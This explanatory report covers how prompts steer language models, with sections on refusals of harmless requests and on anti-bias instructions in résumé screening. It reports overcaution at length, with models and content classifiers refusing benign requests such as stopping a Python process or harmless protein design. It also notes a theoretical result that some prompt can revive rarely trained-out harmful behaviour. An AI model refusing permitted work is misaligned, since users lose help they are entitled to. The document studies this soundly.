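# Steering Language Models by Prompt: Refusals, Bias and How Fine the Control Is

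## What a prompt can change, and what fine control means

Prompt-based steering means changing how a language model behaves by changing the text it receives rather than the model itself. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Most people and companies that use a model cannot retrain it, but they can change its prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it writes its answer. The prompt may include instructions from the company that runs the service, documents, examples, the conversation so far and the user's latest question.

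People use prompts to steer a model's tone, layout and many other things. Two uses bear on safety and fairness. One is to stop over-refusal, where a model turns down a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, often because it resembles a harmful one. The other is to reduce bias with a debiasing prompt, an instruction or set of examples meant to make the model treat groups of people alike. In either case the added text may be a single sentence, and the practical question is how much it can change the model's behavior and how precisely.

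### How the text before the answer shapes the answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, write this probability as P(xₙ₊₁ | x), where x is the sequence so far and xₙ₊₁ is the next token. Software then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A 300-word reply takes roughly 400 rounds.

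A prompt acts only through x. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the probabilities depend on the text so far. The likely next words after "Dear Madam, we regret" are "to inform you", while after "Hi! So sorry" they are more like "about that". Each token the model writes also becomes part of the text it continues from, so a reply that opens with "Hi!" is more likely to stay informal. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect in conversation, where a model's refusal to say something racist becomes part of the text and makes the model less likely to comply later.

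Short instructions work well because developers train models to follow them. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, may respond to "Write an apology to a customer" with another exercise of the same kind, since lists of exercises are common in its training data. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) recounts that base models such as GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples but could not follow arbitrary instructions. Developers close this gap with instruction tuning, which is further training on many pairs of an instruction and a suitable response, drawn from tasks as different as translation and arithmetic. Tuned models then also do well on tasks that were not among the pairs.

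Tuning may create rather little of a model's ability to follow instructions. Hewitt (2024) reported in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that training a model on responses alone, with no instructions, still produced a model that followed instructions. Training on a narrow set of instruction-response pairs, such as requests for poems, also carried over to requests for recipes. Hewitt took the first result as a sign that the base model already holds a mapping from instructions to responses, which tuning reveals. On that reading, "Be brief" works because the model already has many ways of being brief and the prompt only has to select among them.

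Developers now want models to do more than follow instructions literally. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, sets the goal that models understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. This goal should make vague instructions more useful, but it also leaves more for the model to fill in, and the model may do so differently for different queries.

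### Forms of steering text

Suppose a bicycle shop uses a model to answer customers' emails, and the owner finds the replies stiff. Any of these invented lines might help:

- a direct instruction: "Write the way a friendly shop assistant talks."
- added context: "Most people who write to us are students buying their first bike."
- a few-shot example, which is a worked example of the wanted behaviour: "To a customer with a late parcel we wrote: 'So sorry, it's on the van and should reach you by four.'"
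- a persona, a described character for the model to adopt: "You are Sam, who has run the repair counter for ten years."
- a request to reason first: "Before replying, work out what mood the customer is in and what tone would suit it."

A prompt with no worked examples is called zero-shot. The instruction states its target directly, whereas the line about students leaves the model to infer that a relaxed tone would suit them. Examples convey things that are hard to put into words, but they also convey unintended patterns. If every sample reply happens to be two lines long, the model may copy the length along with the tone. A persona brings many traits, including some the owner may not have thought about, so Sam might express opinions on electric bikes. When asked to reason first, the model writes additional context, and its final reply depends on that text too.

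*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats all such wording as a way of shaping how a fixed model interprets its input. A prompt's effect therefore has a direction as well as a size, so a comparison of two prompts has to establish both whether their answers differ and what kind of answer each prompt favours.

Where the steering text goes also matters. Chat services divide the prompt into a system prompt, which the developer or operator writes and places before the user's messages, and a user prompt, which the user types. The shop's customers normally don't see the system prompt. The model receives both parts as one sequence, and special tokens can mark where each part begins. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes such markers in instruction-tuning data. Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's *Our approach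 to the Model Spec* sets out such a ranking, called the Chain of Command. In the October 2026 version, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

Moving a sentence between the system prompt and the user prompt can change the answer even when the wording stays the same. *Position is Power* (2025) tested this on six commercial models with 50 descriptions of demographic groups. The models wrote about the groups more negatively when information about the user was in the system prompt than when the same information was in the user prompt. Placing it in the system prompt also tended to move their rankings in resource-allocation tasks further from those they gave without the information.

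### Retraining and activation steering

Retraining changes the model's weights, which takes computing power and access to them. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations, its internal numerical states, while it writes. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) describes a common recipe. A researcher runs the model on texts that show some trait and on texts that do not, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations at every token position pushes its output towards the trait, and a multiplier sets how hard. Mishra and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, almost surely no prompt would produce exactly the same activations as steering. The proof does not cover the model's output, so a prompt might still produce the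 same text.

It has become less clear whether prompting or activation steering works better. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, regarded retraining and activation steering as generally more effective than prompting, and studied prompting because ordinary users often have no access to the other two. But Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, found that prompting did better than activation steering overall on three models of seven to nine billion weights. On one of them, Gemma-2-9B, a plain instruction averaged 3.10 and the best activation method 2.56, on a scale from 0 to 4 that combined success at the target with fluency and attention to the user's question. Activation methods are still improving. One that imitates the internal effect of a prompt, presented in *Steer Like the LLM*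 (2026), compared well with prompting on two benchmarks but did worse on more complex instructions.

### Four respects in which control can be fine or coarse

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop adds one sentence to the system prompt: "Be slightly less formal." We can judge its effect by comparing the new replies with a baseline, here the replies to the same emails without that sentence. Miehling and colleagues define prompt steerability as how far, and how accurately, a model's behaviour can move from its baseline towards a requested target. They include the baseline because a model that is already chatty has little room to become chattier.

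Granularity of control is how finely someone can set the behaviour. Control can be fine or coarse in four respects, and the owner's sentence can succeed in one but fail in another.

Specificity is how precisely a prompt defines its target. "Less formal" sets a general aim and lets the model choose how to meet it. "Use contractions and the customer's first name" prescribes a manner, and "Open every reply with 'Hi'" prescribes exact words. Xu and colleagues use a similar scale, from what to express, to how to express it, to the particular words that must appear. More specific instructions are easier to check, but a reply can open with "Hi" and still be formal.

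In a request for a "slightly less formal" reply, the word "slightly" sets the degree of change. If the baseline reply began "Dear Ms Okafor, we regret the delay to your order", then "Hello Ms Okafor, sorry your order is late" is about right, and "heyyy, total nightmare, so sorry!!" goes too far. Moving too much or too little in the requested direction is miscalibration. An owner who gets too little change may try "noticeably less formal", then "much less formal", and at some point reach saturation, where stronger wording has no further effect or even reverses the change.

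The owner asked only for a change in formality. If the new replies also leave out the refund deadline, or promise delivery dates that the old ones deliberately omitted, those are side effects, and the control lacks selectivity. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measures miscalibration and side effects separately, which is useful because larger models showed less miscalibration but hardly fewer side effects.

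Consistency across queries is the easiest of the four to miss, because an average can hide its absence. If half the replies do not change and the other half shift twice as far toward casual as the owner wanted, the average shift is exactly "slight", but no customer has received a slightly less formal reply. Consistency does not require an identical tone in every reply. Someone reporting an injury from a snapped pedal should probably get a more careful reply than someone asking about bells, and the owner would want the sentence to work on both emails without making the first reply breezy.

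### Prompts that exist and prompts that someone can find

Two theoretical works suggest at first sight that prompting can achieve almost anything. Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a weighted mixture of components that behave differently. A prompt containing text typical of one component raises that component's weight, and with enough of it the model behaves almost entirely like that component. Under their assumptions, chiefly that the component is sufficiently distinct from the rest, any behaviour with a probability above zero can become dominant under some prompt. They were concerned with safety, since their theorem implies that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can still bring it back. Adding a protective system prompt only means that the prompt has to be longer.

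The prompt length needed to bring out a behaviour grows slowly, with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity. Suppose a casual style has one millionth of the weight in the mixture, and each casual sentence in the prompt is 20 times likelier under that style than under the rest of the mixture. Each such sentence multiplies the odds of the casual style by 20, so five of them multiply the odds by 3.2 million, taking them from a million to one against to about three to one in favour.

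Bhargava and colleagues took 5,000 snippets of Wikipedia text, each 8 to 32 tokens long, and searched for a prefix of at most ten tokens that would make the model's top choice the token that really came next. Across three models, they succeeded more than 97% of the time. When the target was instead one of the 75 tokens the model already rated most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. A prefix of four tokens or fewer could make even some of the least likely tokens the top choice. For targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, though, the search succeeded only 46% of the time on the model Falcon-7b. A failed search does not prove that no suitable prefix exists. However, the paper does prove a limit for self-attention, the component in which tokens exchange information. If the existing text moves the output too far from the desired one, no prefix of a given length can correct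 it, though a longer one may.

These results are of limited use to the owner of the bicycle shop. Bhargava and colleagues controlled a single token, while a reply to a customer has hundreds. They also ran a new automated search for every snippet, and for prefixes of four tokens or more the search used gradients, information from inside the model that a user with only a text box does not have. Wolf and colleagues construct their prompts by drawing sentences from the component that shows the behaviour. In their experiments a specially retrained copy of the model stood in for that component, but an owner who had a copy that already wrote in the right tone would hardly need the prompt. Miehling and colleagues remark that neither work describes what form a successful prompt takes. People without such tools have to guess at wording, and Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Producible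 May Not Be Reachable* that people often fail to get outputs that the model can demonstrably produce.

If the owner finds wording that works on one email, it may still fail on the next. "For every query there is a prompt that works" is a weaker statement than "there is a prompt that works for every query", just as every door in a building can have a key without there being a master key. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms from control engineering in *GenCtrl*. An output is reachable from a given starting text if some input leads to it from that text. A model is controllable over a range of outputs if every output in the range is reachable from every starting text. Controllability still allows a different input for each starting text, whereas a system prompt has to use one wording for all of them, even though queries differ in how strongly they already favour a particular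 kind of reply.

Cheng and colleagues tested the weaker property on a task much like the owner's. They asked for stories at a set level of formality between 0 and 1, starting from many conversation openings. After each attempt, they told the model whether it had been too formal or too informal. They had first checked that the extreme scores were attainable. Without worked examples, none of three models with three to four billion weights was fully controllable within five turns, even though the standard required success from only 90% of the openings. With five examples in the prompt, two of the three were. In a further test without examples, a model with 14 billion weights missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 if requests and results were drawn at random.

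## System prompts that reduce refusals of harmless requests

A programmer whose software has frozen may ask a chatbot "How to kill a Python process", meaning how to stop a running program written in the programming language Python. Some models refuse to help. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* that this harmless request resembles a violent one because it contains the word "kill" and even the phrase "how to kill a python".

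An operator who cannot retrain the model can instead add a line to the system prompt, such as "Our users are programmers" or "Answer whenever the request is harmless". The line may lead the model to answer requests it should refuse, so a fair test needs to include those requests as well as harmless ones.

### Two refusal rates

Researchers usually assemble a set of harmless requests and a set of harmful ones, and report the share of each that the model refuses. XSTest, the first test set devoted to over-refusal, has 250 harmless requests that sound harmful. *Mitigating Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models* (Ray and Bhalani, 2024) describes the ten types of request in it. Some use a word in a harmless sense ("kill a process") or in a figure of speech ("kill time"), while others concern video games, historical crimes or the private lives of fictional characters. Small edits, such as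 replacing "process" with "person", turn such requests into harmful counterparts.

OR-Bench is far larger, with 80,000 requests, though researchers often use only a harder subset of about a thousand. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* that models represent much of the full set in nearly the same way as plainly harmless requests, and so refuse few of those requests. The team built MORBench from 8,400 requests that models were more likely to refuse, covering seven languages and twelve categories.

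Suppose the bicycle shop collects 100 harmless requests that sound suspicious, such as one from a customer who has lost the key to her own lock, and 100 harmful ones, such as requests for help with stealing bikes. (The numbers are invented.) With the current system prompt, the model refuses 20 of the harmless requests and 96 of the harmful ones. The owner tries two new lines. With the first, the model refuses 6 harmless and 95 harmful requests, and with the second, 6 harmless and 71 harmful. Both lines remove 14 of the 20 over-refusals, but the second raises the number of harmful requests that get an answer from 4 to 29. That increase would not show up in a test that used only harmless requests.

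A combined score can hide this too. With a third line, the model might refuse 2 harmless and 78 harmful requests. It would then handle 98 + 78 = 176 of the 200 requests correctly, as many as with the original prompt (80 + 96), but it would answer 22 harmful requests instead of 4. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) summarises models by Youden's J, the refusal rate on high-risk requests minus the rate on harmless ones. In the shop's case, the same subtraction gives 76 percentage points for both the original prompt and the third line, so the difference is visible only when the two rates are reported separately.

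Refusal rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count refusals differently. Ray and Bhalani read every answer themselves and counted partial refusals as failures. Others search for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" or have a language model classify the answers.

### What happens when the system prompt favours helpfulness or safety

Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, wrote four system prompts for Qwen3-8B. One told the model to put helpfulness before safety, one to balance the two equally, and one to put safety first. The fourth was only the sentence "Please refuse to answer me!" The researchers tested all four on the harmless requests in XSTest, OR-Bench and OKTest.

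Wording that stressed safety made over-refusal worse. But no prompt made Qwen3-8B refuse every question, not even an instruction to answer none. For some requests, even a blunt order doesn't shift the probabilities of the next words enough to produce a refusal.

A system prompt can also make a compliant opening much more likely without changing the reply's first word. When Qwen3-8B refused to answer a question about killing in a video game, Qi and colleagues found that its first word, "I", had a probability of 60.80%, while "Sure" had 0.41%. In their main tests, the software always picked the most likely token, so a new system prompt could make "Sure" fifty times as likely, at about 20%, and the reply would still begin with "I".

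System prompts have a similar effect on models that take spoken requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) compared system prompts that stressed helpfulness, scrutiny or safety on several such models. Safety prompts generally raised refusals significantly, and helpfulness prompts tended to lower them. Scrutiny prompts made some models more cautious and others less so. MiMo-Audio changed little under any of the three.

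### Asking the model to explain the request first

An operator can also ask the model to work out what a request means before responding, without adjusting the balance between helpfulness and safety. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, tried this on five chat models from Google and Meta. They compared a prompt to respond directly with a prompt to reason about the request step by step first. The table gives their results on XSTest, with compliance rates on the harmless requests converted to refusal rates.

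| Model | Harmless requests refused, direct | Harmless requests refused, explaining first | Harmful requests answered, direct | Harmful requests answered, explaining first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B | 52% | 46% | 0% | 1% |
| Gemma-1-7B | 48% | 32% | 2% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 16% | 6% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% | 6% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 7% | 2% | 1% |

Refusals of harmless requests fell on every model, and answers to harmful ones changed by at most two percentage points. Refusals probably fell because a refusal is a less natural next sentence once a model has written that a process is a computer program. The smallest model improved least, perhaps because its explanations were worse.

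However, Si and colleagues measured the gain against a prompt that asked for a direct response, and that request may itself have affected refusals. The experiment therefore does not measure how much an operator's existing system prompt would improve with an instruction to explain first.

### The 2024 trial and its repetition

The largest reported success for prompting comes from an older study by Ray and Bhalani, which gave XSTest's 250 harmless requests to four models: Llama-2-70B, Gemma 1.1 7B, Command R+ and Phi-3 Mini. The models refused fully or partly in 25.3% of the 1,000 answers. Llama-2 had by far the highest rate, at 59.6%.

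They then tried three kinds of prompting. Few-shot prompts showed the model suitable answers to similar questions. Contextual prompts added missing background. For example, a user who had asked how to gut a fish explained that he was cooking it. Interactive prompts followed up on an unsatisfactory answer with a request such as "make it more helpful and informative". With the best method for each model, refusals fell to 1.8% overall and to 5.6% on Llama-2.

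This figure is much better than an operator could expect from one fixed line. Ray and Bhalani chose the method after seeing which worked best on each model, and they report that few-shot prompting needed its own examples for each sub-category of request. A follow-up also requires the user to notice the refusal and try again. They showed that nearly every harmless request has some prompt that works, but not that one prompt works for all of them. They did not measure the second refusal rate, though they mention that some harmful requests also got answers.

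Qi and colleagues later tested the system prompts from the 2024 paper on three newer models. They averaged refusal rates over three sets of harmless requests and three sets of harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, 2024 prompts | Harmful requests refused, no system prompt | Harmful requests refused, 2024 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32.57% | 46.36% | 99.28% | 98.69% |
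| Gemma-2-9B | 41.21% | 39.87% | 99.71% | 99.24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.77% | 22.69% | 99.44% | 99.47% |

Averaged across test sets, prompts meant to reduce over-refusal increased it on two of the three models. Llama-3-8B's refusals on OR-Bench rose from 67.17% to 92.95%. On Gemma-2-9B, the prompts lowered refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench but raised them on OKTest. On ordinary open-ended requests, the prompts also lowered the average score GPT-4 gave answers for depth, from 3.88 to 3.17.

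The rise may have happened because a prompt about telling safe requests from dangerous ones brings danger into every conversation. Qi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit the effect of their own safety prompts.

### Why one line helps with some requests and not others

The effect of a system prompt on refusals depends heavily on how likely the model already was to refuse. Suppose a new line in the bicycle shop's system prompt divides the odds of refusal by ten, whatever the request. The chance of refusal falls from 2% to 0.2% for a question about squealing brakes, from 70% to about 19% for the customer with the lost key, and from 99.9% to 99% for a third customer's harmless question. The line makes a visible difference only near the boundary, where the model is about as likely to answer as to refuse.

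Pan and colleagues looked for this boundary inside models. They recorded each model's internal state at the last token of a request and projected the states onto two dimensions. Harmless, harmful and over-refused requests formed separate clusters, with the over-refused ones often near the border between the other two. The layout varied with the model and the language of the request, so a system prompt sentence that moves an English request across the border may fail on its Chinese translation. Because the projection leaves out most of the internal state, it can suggest where a request lies but cannot predict how far a given sentence will move it.

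The boundary also explains the trade-off between the two refusal rates. A thief can ask how to cut a lock in exactly the same words as the customer who lost the key. If nothing else in the conversation differs, the two requests lie at the same point, so a more permissive line helps both people. Lowering one rate without the other gets harder as the wording reveals less about intent.

Some requests are near the refusal boundary because they contain wording that the model learned to associate with refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace this to safety training, in which developers pair harmful requests with refusals. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains harmless parts, such as "can you help me" and "create a video". The training example does not mark which part was the problem, so the harmless parts can also become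 cues for refusal, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers.

To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from training requests and keep everything else. They then took a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely refused anything and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with answers. With the harmful examples given a fifth of the total weight, training raised the model's refusal rate on the cleaned-up requests from 3.63% to 71.37%. GPT-4o also reworded these requests in three steps, each further from the original. The refusal rate fell only slightly after the first step, to 70.56%, then to 64.26% and 45.38% as the requests became much vaguer. One request in the set already asked for documents to be taken out of a filing cabinet "legally and securely", so reassuring words do not necessarily cancel a trigger.

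In Lu and colleagues' mathematical account, training a model to refuse a request x changes its probability of refusing another request x′ roughly in proportion to K(x′, x), which measures how similarly the two requests affect the model's weights during training. K was high throughout training between harmful requests and harmless ones that resembled them. After training on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests, the two larger of their three models refused more than 90% of harmful requests, while the refusal rate for harmless lookalikes exceeded 20%.

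Activation steering changes a model's internal states directly, but it has the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) increased the strength of several steering vectors that promote refusal, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at medium strength and closed as the strength increased further.

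### Refusals by models in use in 2026

Over-refusal is now rare in everyday use of some models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the refusal rates of three open-weight models on 100,000 English requests that people had sent to chatbots. Beam refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of those refusals were probably correct, since the sample may have contained harmful requests.

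Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on public test sets in August 2026. The models refused almost none of the requests in XSTest, but they refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set, depending on the model. A near-zero refusal rate on XSTest is therefore no longer much of a guide to how a model handles harder requests.

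Over-refusal also varies widely between models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found rates between 0.26% and 40.70% across 21 models, with almost no correlation between these rates and how often the models complied with harmful requests (r = −0.032). This is consistent with the trade-off described above, which arises when someone makes a given model more or less cautious. The comparison across models suggests that developers can choose a better or worse trade-off, and that a high rate of over-refusal does not make a model much safer.

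Weidener and colleagues ran the most direct test of system prompts on recent models. They asked 19 models for help with protein design, and a third of the requests concerned human proteins with no known security risk. Under a neutral system prompt, refusal rates for these harmless requests ranged from 0% for several models to 91.5% for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%.

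They then sent 36 requests, 12 of them harmless, to five models, five times per prompt. The four conditions were no system prompt, a prompt telling the model that it was a senior researcher who should use judgement about risks, a prompt stating that the user was a qualified researcher doing approved work, and a prompt telling the model to refuse when in doubt. Amazon Nova Pro refused none of the requests under the first three conditions and 86.7% under the fourth. Mistral Large 3's refusal rate rose from 0% to 35.6%.

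The two Claude models' refusal rates on the full set changed by less than seven percentage points, partly because both models refused all 24 riskier requests under every prompt. On the 12 harmless requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% with no system prompt and 61.7% when the prompt described the user as a qualified researcher, a statement an operator might add to reassure the model. With only 12 different requests, the uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap, so the rise could be chance, but there is no sign that the statement reduced refusals.

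Most of the Claude refusals in this test came from a content filter in Anthropic's service. Jordan likewise found that a separate classifier, a program that screens requests or answers, made most of Claude Opus 5's refusals on the hard part of OR-Bench. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers around its model Fable 5.1 will still block some harmless uses, though less often than those around Fable 5 did at launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, went to an older model instead. An operator's sentence about being helpful is addressed to the model, so it may not affect a classifier. The operator also may not know which of the two produced a refusal.

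### Leaving refusals to training or adjusting them in the system prompt

Training can teach a model to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, while a general instruction can only tell it to do so. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained models on pairs of requests that named the same event or institution but asked for different things, such as a factual explanation and persuasion. Refusals of the harmless requests fell sharply, while refusals of harmful ones stayed high. Si and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B on refusals that came with explanations written by GPT-4. It then complied with 96% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 64% after the same training without explanations, and it complied no more often with harmful requests.

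Xue and colleagues got a more mixed result with a very small dataset, which greatly reduced refusals of harmless requests but let more harmful ones through in one test. They trained Llama-3 on 248 harmless requests built from refusal triggers, in place of about 22,000 general ones. The model refused 59.21% of requests in the hard part of OR-Bench, compared with 99.85% when trained on the general requests, and 0.99% of school mathematics problems, compared with 95.75%. However, on one set of harmful requests, the share that got past the model's refusals was 7.95%, compared with 1.36%.

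Customers complain when a chatbot refuses to explain how to remove a pedal, but someone who gets help with a theft does not report it. An operator who adjusts the system prompt in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen it, with little information about how often the chatbot still refuses harmful requests. A model developer can test the model on large sets of harmful requests before release and correct the problem for every operator at once.

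Still, newer models do not always refuse fewer harmless requests, so operators cannot rely on the next version to fix the problem. Weidener and colleagues found that refusals of harmless protein requests rose from 33.3% in Claude Opus 4.6 to 76.6% in Opus 4.7, though both versions refused all of the most dangerous requests in the test. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses harmless ones more often.

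A system prompt can also supply facts that the model's developer didn't have during training. The bicycle shop knows that its customers often lose keys and that staff can check proof of purchase. A company that sells programming tools knows what its users mean by "kill". Prompts are also quick to change. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models, and largely dealt with the problem by updating its chatbot's system prompt. Those updates aimed for more care, though, and the evidence from 2026 is generally stronger for prompts that make models more cautious than for prompts that make them less so.

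The case for training is stronger when the same harmless request is refused everywhere, as with the Python process. Adjustment by the operator makes most sense when the right answer depends on the service. In those cases, giving the model a specific fact or asking it to explain first seems better than telling it to be helpful in general, because it gives the model some way to tell similar requests apart. Neither is certain to work, as Sonnet 4.6's response to the description of a qualified researcher suggests.

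An operator who tries either should test it on harmful requests and on harmless ones, both those the model used to refuse and those it used to answer. A test with 100 harmful requests may be too small, because a model that answers 1% of such requests would still refuse all 100 more than a third of the time, and one that answers 3% would do so about one time in twenty.

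## Instructions against discrimination in hiring decisions

An employer who screens job applications with a language model can instruct the model not to discriminate. This instruction is easier to test in one respect than a prompt against over-refusal, because nobody has to decide which answer is correct. The tester submits the same application twice under different names, and the answers should match.

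Economists have long run this counterfactual test on human employers. In one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

A single changed answer is weak evidence of discrimination, because language models also react to changes unrelated to race or gender. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranked résumés against job postings using embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists. Changing the name on a résumé ranked in the top five moved it out of the top five 46% of the time on average, but typing errors and missing line breaks sometimes disturbed the rankings about as much. Researchers therefore compare rates over many applications, where random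 changes tend to cancel out and any consistent preference remains.

### Seventy kinds of decision in 2023

Early results for anti-discrimination instructions were encouraging. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 70 short scenarios that each required a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to offer them a job, approve their loan, grant them a visa or go on a date with them. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. The team filled in each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 questions. In another version, they used names and pronouns to indicate race and gender instead of stating them.

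They put the questions to Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model of the time, and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word. From these they calculated

p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) and the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)).

A group's discrimination score is the average difference between its log-odds of a "yes" and those of a 60-year-old white man in the same scenarios. A score of zero means no difference, and a score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. The score uses log-odds because when a model already answers "yes" 95% of the time, the probability can rise by at most five percentage points, so a difference in probabilities would understate how strongly the model favours a group.

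Without any added instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups over the white man, and disfavoured people over 60. The preferences by race were weaker when the model had only a name to go on. Tamkin and colleagues then tried several kinds of instruction:

- a statement that it was "really important" for demographics not to influence the decision, with one, two or four uses of "really"
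- a statement that the user did not support affirmative action
- a warning that discrimination in either direction would have legal consequences
- an explanation that the profile included personal characteristics only because of a technical quirk, with a request to decide as if someone had removed them
- a combination of the legal warning and the imagined removal
- a request for an unbiased answer free of stereotypes
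- a request to think aloud first about how to avoid bias, in one version with a note that the model tended to favour historically disadvantaged groups.

The legal warning and the imagined removal best balanced reducing bias with preserving the model's original answers. Each left an average score of about 0.15, enough to move a 50% chance to about 54%, and the answers still correlated at about 92% with the original ones. The correlation matters because a prompt that made the model say yes to everybody could also score zero. Combining the two was also among the most effective options. Some of the remaining instructions brought scores close to zero, and others had more moderate effects.

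The style of the question also affected discrimination, which increased with an anxious, emotional version and decreased with a formal bulleted list. Scores varied about as much between styles as between instructions, an early sign that an instruction's success might depend on the text around it. Each scenario was only a paragraph long, and Tamkin and colleagues cautioned that longer material such as résumés could change the results.

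### The same instructions with a company's details added

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how well anti-bias instructions work when a model screens real résumés. They took up to 120 information technology résumés and made copies that differed only in names, email addresses and pronouns, which signalled that the candidate was a Black or White man or woman. The model had to say whether the employer should interview the candidate.

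Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another was a slightly modified version of the legal warning from the 2023 study. A third asked the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions and unnecessary requirements. The longest, three paragraphs on equal opportunity, warned against favouring any group.

In the simple setting, the prompt included no specific information about the employer. In the realistic setting, it included a company's name and a description of its culture from its public careers page. The table shows results for yes-or-no answers with and without details about Meta. Each gap is the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, calculated from the published rates.

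| Model | Simple setting, average gap | With Meta's details, average gap | With Meta's details, range over the four instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 4.1 to 14.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 7.2 to 12.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 7.1 to 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 5.4 to 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 1.3 to 9.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.8 to 4.5 |
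| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 3.5 |

Average gaps that were close to zero in the simple setting reached almost 12 points. This was several times the gap in the experiment with human employers, and in the opposite direction. Every clear gap favoured Black over White candidates or women over men, and the gender gaps were usually smaller.

Models accepted most candidates in the simple setting and far fewer in the realistic one. This could explain part of the increase, because more candidates were close enough to the borderline for a small preference to matter, but it does not explain all of it. With the short legal reminder and Meta's details, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 53% of White and 64% of Black candidates, so the odds of acceptance were about 1.6 times as high for Black candidates. In the simple setting it accepted 79% of White candidates. The same ratio of odds would have produced a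 gap of about seven points there, but the actual gap was half a point.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer brought the average race gaps below four points on Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Claude model, with Meta's details still in the prompt. But the gaps rose again, to between about five and eight points, when Karvonen and Marks added a rule that the company had more than 200 applicants for ten interviews and would accept only people in roughly the top 10% of the profession. With this rule and the long text on equal opportunity in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 36% of men and 50% of women with the same résumés.

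Meta's page mentions people from all backgrounds, so the models might have been following the company's stated wishes. To check, Karvonen and Marks deleted the section with that language, and the gaps remained about the same size. Details about the software company Palantir and a job in Texas also produced gaps in favour of Black and female candidates. The gaps probably favour these groups because of the models' training. Tamkin and colleagues had speculated that a similar pattern in Claude 2.0 arose because training meant to counter racism and sexism carried over into a general preference for the groups concerned.

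### Colleges, and what the written reasons left out

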